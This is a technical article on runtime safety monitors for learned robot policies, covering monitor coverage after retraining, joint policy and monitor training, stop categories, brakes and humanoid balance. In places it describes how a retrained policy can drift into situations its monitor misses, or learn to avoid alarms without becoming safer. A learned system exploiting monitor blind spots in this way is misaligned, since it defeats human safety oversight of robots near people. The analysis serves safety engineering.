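### Training that changes what the monitor catches

Retraining a policy changes which situations it handles poorly, so it can change the covariance even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this effect with a simulated car. They saved five versions of a neural network at successive stages as it learned to drive through reinforcement learning. The monitor, which was the same for all five, was a conventional program that used a laser scanner, a sensor the network did not use. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and triggered emergency braking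 if a crash was likely.

Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The team first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same driving with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept an early false alarm from changing the events leading to the crash. The monitor's catch rate, which Terrosi and colleagues call coverage, is the share of these crashes that it prevented.

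The table compares version 2 with version 5, the most thoroughly trained.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, version 2 → 5 | Catch rate, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
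| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, version 5 had 26 to 42% fewer crashes than version 2. With the monitor, it crashed more often than version 2 at every traffic level. It averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor, compared with the 0.107 expected if the monitor's catch rate had stayed the same.

The result depends partly on the choice of versions, because version 5 with the monitor was safer than versions 1, 3 and 4 at every traffic level. The 4% difference in normal traffic may also be due to chance. All five versions drove very poorly. The monitor could not cause crashes here, although sudden braking sometimes does on real roads. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

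Suppose a policy makes 100 dangerous errors in a given period and the monitor catches 90 of them.

| Policy | Errors the monitor catches | Errors it misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After retraining removes 80 of the caught errors | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The same, but retraining also adds 5 missed errors | 10 | 15 | 40% |

In the second row, the catch rate falls sharply but the number of accidents stays at 10. Removing errors that the monitor would have caught therefore does no harm in itself. Accidents increase only if the policy makes more errors that the monitor misses, as in the last row, even though total errors there fall by three-quarters.

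Developers have good reason to first remove the errors that the monitor catches, because every stop interrupts production and leaves a record to learn from. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) use data from a safety controller to adjust a policy so that the controller takes over less often, while changing the policy as little as possible. But such data reflect only the dangers that the safety controller can predict. A policy that learns mainly to avoid stops might even learn to act in situations where the monitor is poor at detecting danger. Terrosi and colleagues do not determine whether training on a monitor's alerts makes the loss of coverage worse.

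### Fixed limits and monitors that predict hazards

The monitor in the car experiment had to recognise obstacles and predict crashes, which is harder in some situations than in others. The example arm's speed check only compares a measured speed with 250 mm/s. It detects a speed of 400 mm/s equally well whether the policy is reaching for a familiar part or has misread an image.

If the monitor is equally likely to miss an error in every situation, the covariance is zero, whatever the policy does. The probability that both fail is then the product of their average failure probabilities, and retraining the policy changes only the number of demands on the monitor. A fixed limit comes close to this if its remaining failures are random hardware faults unrelated to the policy's behaviour.

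Where the probability varies, a designer can use its highest value in any situation as a conservative bound:

P(both fail) ≤ P(policy errs) × highest probability that the monitor misses

In the earlier example this gives 0.00199 × 0.1, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is twice the true value, but safe to use. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a related bound for systems in which one channel contains software and the other only hardware. The bound needs the software's average failure probability and information about how much the hardware's difficulty varies, which engineers can often estimate. It suits a simple hardware monitor better than one that interprets camera images.

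Retraining can still weaken a fixed limit in three ways:

- **The policy may move the arm more abruptly.** With the same 20 ms reaction time as before, doubling the acceleration to 10 m/s² raises the tool's peak speed from 350 to 450 mm/s. The designer should therefore base safety distances on the highest acceleration the drives can produce, not on the old policy's behaviour.
- **The policy may make more use of conditions in which the monitor is inaccurate.** If the monitor has the wrong length for one of two tools, a policy that starts to prefer that tool exposes the error more often.
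- **The policy may cause harm within the limits.** If retraining leaves mostly slow errors, such as crushing a hand, the monitor still enforces its limit perfectly but prevents a smaller share of injuries.

The advantage also shrinks if the speed limit depends on whether a person is nearby. Comparing the speed to the limit is still simple, but detecting the person may be hard in the same situations where the policy makes mistakes. The designer then has to test the policy and the person detector together, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend after every change to a learned component.

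### Training the policy and the monitor together

Some monitors are themselves learned. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with barrier certificates, which are functions that give each state of a system a risk score. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 outside the safe region and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the starting score is an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region, so a starting score of 0.05 means a probability of at most 5%.

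A score learned from data may break the third rule, so the monitor of Cao and colleagues tests that rule while the system runs. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *M*, which starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies *M* by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the score and λ is a weight chosen before the step. A steady rise in the score makes *M* grow quickly. In the basic version, the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α, which limits the probability of a false alarm in each run to α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20.

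On one simulated benchmark, Cao and colleagues retrained the policy and the barrier together on the recorded runs. The table gives the results for a million runs.

| Measure | Original policy, no stop | Original policy, stopped at the alarm | Policy and barrier retrained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 46.69% | 46.69% | None |
| Runs that left the safe region | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |

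Joint retraining made the system about a thousand times safer, but about 400 of a million runs (0.04%) still left the safe region, all without an alarm. Stopping at the alarm had prevented 47% of the original policy's exits, but with the retrained monitor it would have prevented none of the remaining ones. The absence of alarms after joint training is therefore poor evidence of safety. The new barrier may still be valid, because even a valid barrier permits some exits and the monitor tests the barrier rather than predicting exits. However, the policy and the barrier were trained on the same recorded runs, so both could miss a danger absent from those runs.

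Cao and colleagues also tested a large pretrained robot policy on three household tasks, such as opening a drawer. They added faults that turned its commands in the wrong direction or pushed the robot's hand. Without a stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm at the alarm reduced this to 19, and an updated policy reduced it to 1. They corrected only the policy's action outputs, so the test does not show how joint training would work on a robot.

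Many of the missed exits were fast. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. A fixed zone limit can act on the first position reading beyond the boundary. Developers who retrain a policy and a learned monitor together should therefore keep the safety-rated speed and zone limits out of the training process. They should also test the new pair on situations that neither was trained on, and count every dangerous run, including those without an alarm.

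## An independent way to stop, and robots that cannot simply cut power

A monitor that detects a violation must also stop the motion. If it can only do this by sending a stop request to the motion controller, a fault in that controller can keep the arm moving.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which are unrelated to the structural Categories of ISO 13849-1.

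| Stop category | Sequence | Role of the motion controller | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor removes motor power at once | None | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then the monitor removes power | Slows the arm | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and keep holding it | Slows and holds the arm | On |

The monitor can remove power by opening contactors in the supply to the drives. Contacts can weld shut, so designers usually put two contactors in series and check that both open. The alternative, safe torque off (STO), leaves the supply connected and blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors. A motor keeps turning only if the transistors switch in sequence, so blocking the signals removes its torque within milliseconds. If two transistors have short-circuited, a synchronous motor with five pole pairs can still jerk by up to 36 degrees, but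 a 100:1 gearbox reduces that to 0.36 degrees at the joint.

Neither method slows the joint. A motor without torque coasts, and gravity pulls a raised arm down, so the spring-loaded brakes have to stop the arm and hold it. The monitor must therefore be able to engage the brakes itself by cutting their current. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety sub-functions according to EN 61800-5-2* lists STO and safe brake control as separate functions, so a buyer has to check for both.

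### Letting the motion controller do the braking

In a category 0 stop, the brakes grip each joint separately, so the tool leaves its planned path and the shock stresses the gearboxes and encoders. In a category 1 stop, the motion controller slows all six joints together. But the motion controller may be the faulty part, so the monitor has to limit how long it relies on that controller. The monitor can remove power after a fixed time, or as soon as the arm's speed rises above the expected braking ramp. SEW-Eurodrive lists these versions as SS1-t and SS1-r, respectively.

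Suppose the example arm is moving at 2 m/s. Its motors can slow the tool at 5 m/s², and its brakes alone can slow it at 4 m/s². The table gives the distance the tool travels after the monitor has reacted, including the case in which the motion controller does not act on the stop request and keeps the arm at top speed.

| Type of stop | Motion controller works | Motion controller ignores the request |
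|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | 500 mm | 500 mm |
| Category 1, power off after 0.5 seconds | 400 mm | 1,500 mm |
| Category 1, power off at 100 mm/s above the ramp | 400 mm | 540 mm |
| Request to the motion controller only | 400 mm | No limit |

With the ramp check, the monitor detects the missing slowdown after 20 ms, so the faulty motion controller adds only 40 mm to a category 0 stop. The designer has to position the boundary plane for a stopping distance of 540 mm, not 400 mm. Running the timer as well protects against an encoder fault that makes the braking look normal.

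### Universal Robots' stop functions

The Danish robot maker Universal Robots describes its version of this arrangement in its *Safety Functions Table*, which rates every safety function at PL d, Category 3, with a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The table defines the safe state as a stop with drive power removed. If the robot exceeds a limit or detects a fault, it reaches that state through a category 1 or category 0 stop.

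The emergency stop is category 1, meaning the robot commands all joints to stop and removes power once it has confirmed they are still. The safeguard stop, which a light curtain or scanner typically triggers, is category 2. The drives stay powered so that work can resume quickly, but Universal Robots describes the standstill as monitored. The motion controller can therefore hold the arm in place without being the only protection against unexpected movement.

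Two further functions limit the stopping time and stopping distance in advance. The robot continuously works out how quickly it could stop and reduces its speed if a stop would take too long or too far. For a distance limit *D*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the speed *v* has to satisfy:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*

With a stopping-distance limit of 100 mm, a reaction time of 20 ms and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the example arm could move at about 0.9 m/s. Universal Robots gives tolerances of 40 mm and 50 ms for these functions and says that using them removes the need for periodic checks of stopping performance. That claim seems optimistic if someone can enter the wrong payload. If a heavier part cut the real deceleration to 4 m/s², the arm would need 120 mm to stop, so the payload test described earlier is still worthwhile.

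Stopping does not remove every hazard. If the arm has trapped a hand, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped. When Universal Robots' force limit triggers a stop, the standard controller backs the arm off slightly. The safety controller allows a fixed time for this movement before initiating a stop, but the company excludes the movement from the safety function. The protection also does not cover the gripper, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. An emergency stop cuts power to the tool connections, so a gripper that needs power to hold a part may drop it.

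### Brakes that also hold the arm every day

The monitor may have two processors and two ways to cut power, but each joint of the example arm has only one brake, which also holds the joint whenever the arm parks. Oil or wear can weaken this brake without any visible effect until the monitor cuts power, because the motors hold the arm during normal work.

Most brake wear comes from stops at speed. If the brakes can withstand 5,000 such stops, a policy that triggers one category 0 stop an hour will wear them out in about seven months of continuous running. In a category 1 stop that works properly, the brakes close on a joint that is already still, so they wear very little.

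A brake test checks for hidden weakness. With the arm at rest, the monitor closes one brake, the drive pushes against it with a set torque, and the monitor checks the encoder for movement. If the shoulder brake has to hold 60 N·m, passing a test at 80 N·m shows a margin of a third. If a brake develops a hidden weakness at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it is weak 0.44% of the time on average with yearly tests, but only 0.0004% with a test every eight hours.

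The brake test relies on the drive, but the monitor is supposed to be independent of the drive. If the drive applies 40 N·m while reporting 80, a weak brake will pass. To avoid this, the monitor can measure the motor current with its own sensor, or a technician can stretch the arm out with a known weight so that gravity supplies the torque. Neither method proves that the brake can stop a moving joint, so an occasional measured stop from full speed is still necessary.

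### Why a humanoid falls when the power goes off

In all these designs, the monitor can end the danger by removing power. A walking robot has no such option. Its motors continually adjust its posture to keep it upright, and its knees fold when they lose torque. Locking the joints would not save a robot in mid-step, because it would tip over its supporting foot like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height *h* and a small horizontal distance *x* beyond the point of support, gravity accelerates it further away:

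d²*x*/d*t*² = (*g*/*h*)*x*

With *h* at one metre, an offset of 1 cm grows to about 11 cm in one second.

Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 m would release about 1,000 joules, whereas the example arm's 30 kg of moving parts would have at most 60 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s.

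A sudden stop can cause the same fall. Braking harder helps an arm, up to what its joints can withstand, but beyond a certain point it makes a humanoid fall. To come to rest from walking speed *v*, a robot must place its foot near the capture point, roughly *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, where *h* is the height of the centre of mass. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.7 m, that distance is 13 cm. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first.

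### The Siemens test with a Unitree G1

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tested how far existing safety equipment can go with such a robot. The team, from Siemens, had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry a one-inch cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 m. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side. A stop works as follows:

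1. Someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, and a safety-rated input module registers the signal.
2. A certified safety controller outside the robot decides to stop it.
3. The controller sends a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi, using the black-channel protocol PROFIsafe.
4. A software controller on the robot's ordinary Linux computer receives the message.
5. This software commands the robot's walking policy to halt and keep its balance.

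The robot cannot resume until an operator acknowledges the stop. There are no contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall.

To show what is missing, Ding and colleagues cite failure rates from a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop. They did not calculate these rates for the G1 cell.

| Part of the chain | Conventional example | PFH in the example | Counterpart in the G1 cell |
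|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency stop button |
| Evaluation | Safety controller and its modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller and input module |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless message, onboard software and walking policy |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The conventional chain would fail dangerously about once in 15,500 years, well within PL e. For the G1 cell, engineers could calculate failure rates for the first two parts in the usual way, but nobody has a failure rate for the robot's reaction. If the reaction failed once in 10,000 hours, the certified equipment would contribute less than 0.01% of the total failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the complete system.

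### Specified, configured and measured times

The study separates times that come from a data sheet, times that engineers set and times that the team measured.

| Step | Source of the value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | Specified | 11 ms |
| Input module filters the signal | Configured | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | Measured | 15 to 40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | Measured | 30 to 39 ms |
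| Watchdog limit for the wireless message | Configured | 192 ms |
| Robot's software receives the command | Measured | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | Measured | 0.3 to 1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum when the message delay is 39 ms, the slowest they measured. But the system tolerates a delay of up to 192 ms before its watchdog acts, which raises the sum to 1.27 seconds. The longer time is the safer basis for a design, though it still assumes a one-second halt, which is the longest the team observed and not a proven maximum.

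The ISO rule for placing a light curtain uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, at which a person covers 2.0 m in 1.27 seconds. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects adds 0.13 m for a hand reaching through. If the robot is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, it can add another 0.64 m in that time. The total is 2.8 m, almost the length of the cell.

The team also interrupted communication in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety controller. They tried each three times, and in all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 22% of such stops would fail. The robot's own computer was still working in every trial.

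### Where the independence ends

A crash of the onboard Linux computer is much harder to handle. The software that receives the stop message and the policy that carries it out both run on that computer, so one fault can disable both. The external safety controller can detect that the robot has stopped replying, but it has no safe action left because it cannot make the robot balance and has no contactors to open.

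The example arm's monitor signals the motion controller to help stop the arm, and cuts power if the controller does not do so. The G1's monitor has no such fallback, so its stop depends entirely on the software it supervises. Better wireless links or a second external controller would not change this. Ding and colleagues locate the gap at the interface between the onboard stop software and the balancing policy. Running the stop software on safety-rated hardware would help it receive the stop message more reliably, but the policy would still have to keep the robot upright.

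### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to judge whether a G1 could stop safely from its current state. Their emergency stop switches control to a fallback controller meant to bring the robot to a stable stance. A state's safe-stoppability is the probability that the fallback does so within a set time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint passing its limit. If the network's estimate of this probability becomes too low, the monitor can trigger the fallback while a safe stop may still be possible.

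The team recorded states during a pick-and-place task, loaded them into a simulator and ran the fallback from each one to see whether it succeeded. Most states were easy, so they repeatedly added samples where the network made mistakes. With 7,339 samples, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a similar number of evenly spaced samples. On five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones.

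Changing the alarm threshold trades missed dangers for false alarms, as these simulation results show:

| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Intermediate | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. That figure matches the SIL 2 range for rarely needed safety functions, which may fail in up to 1% of demands, but PFH is the right measure for a working robot. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, missing 0.6% of them would mean 6 × 10⁻³ missed unsafe states per hour, about 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. A SIL also requires suitable hardware and a controlled development process, which an accuracy score cannot replace. The more cautious Siemens study, which shares three authors with Sun's paper, says that such a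 monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% because hard braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet. Most unsafe cases in the simulation were collisions of the upper body while the feet stayed still, so the results are weaker evidence about falls. The monitor can help a robot avoid stopping at a bad moment, but its prediction assumes that the fallback controller works, and it cannot keep the robot upright if the balancing computer fails.

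### A certified controller for balance

The most direct solution is a separate safety-rated computer that can balance the robot when the main computer fails. It would need its own tilt and joint sensors and direct access to the drives. The pendulum experiment described earlier used a simple backup controller in this way, but a humanoid is harder to balance because it has dozens of joints and its contact with the floor changes.

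A balancing robot also needs more redundancy than an arm. An arm's monitor can stop the arm as soon as its channels disagree, but a balancing robot has to keep running on the correct channel, so it needs a third channel or diagnostics that reliably identify the faulty one. Its motors, drives and battery need backups too, because no controller can balance the robot on a knee that has lost its torque.

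Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit that used an external safety controller and would fall if communication failed. The company then added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling. Agility still considered these measures insufficient and kept its robots behind barriers.

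Digit 5, which Agility announced in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Agility runs the detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer for safety applications, and NVIDIA offers the accompanying safety software in early access. Certified detection would be an improvement, but it would not certify the robot's balance.

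### Stable bases, sitting down and fences

A wheeled base avoids the problem if the robot's centre of mass stays well inside its wheels. The monitor can then cut power and apply brakes as it would for an arm. The braking must be gentle enough not to tip the robot forwards, which starts to happen when its deceleration exceeds *gb*/*h*, where *b* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. With *b* at 0.25 m and *h* at 0.8 m, the limit is about 3 m/s². For factories with flat floors, wheels seem much easier to certify than legs.

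A legged robot can instead sit or kneel before the monitor removes power. It needs a working balance controller during the descent, which may take a second or two, but it needs no software to stay on the floor. Short-circuiting the motor windings makes the motors resist movement and could slow a collapse without any software, but the robot would still land on whatever was beneath it.

Of these measures, only keeping people out gives a legged robot an independent stop with today's certified parts. A fence can have a gate that stays locked until the robot has sat down and two contactors have opened. If the robot falls instead, it falls inside the fence, where nobody can be. A light curtain needs much more space. Suppose the curtain triggers a power cut, the equipment reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes a second to fall. A person could walk 1.8 m in those 1.1 seconds, and a robot of Digit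 5's height could land another 1.8 m away, so the curtain would have to stand about 3.6 m from the robot's working area. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. This is a fair commercial objection, but a shared enclosure for several robots would avoid part of the cost.

### Progress on ISO 25785-1

Existing standards leave a gap for these machines. ISO explains in its proposal for a new standard that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces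 closed to the public. A second part will cover complete applications.

ISO had a working draft in June 2025 and has since begun consultation on a committee draft. Later stages normally include a public enquiry and final approval. DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the result as a European and German standard.

China is moving faster on standards for what humanoids can do. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that would add many more by 2028, including some on safety governance. The speed limit reduces the force of a collision and the momentum the robot must absorb when it stops. It does little to reduce the energy of a fall, because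 a 129 kg robot that topples from a standstill releases about 1,000 joules.
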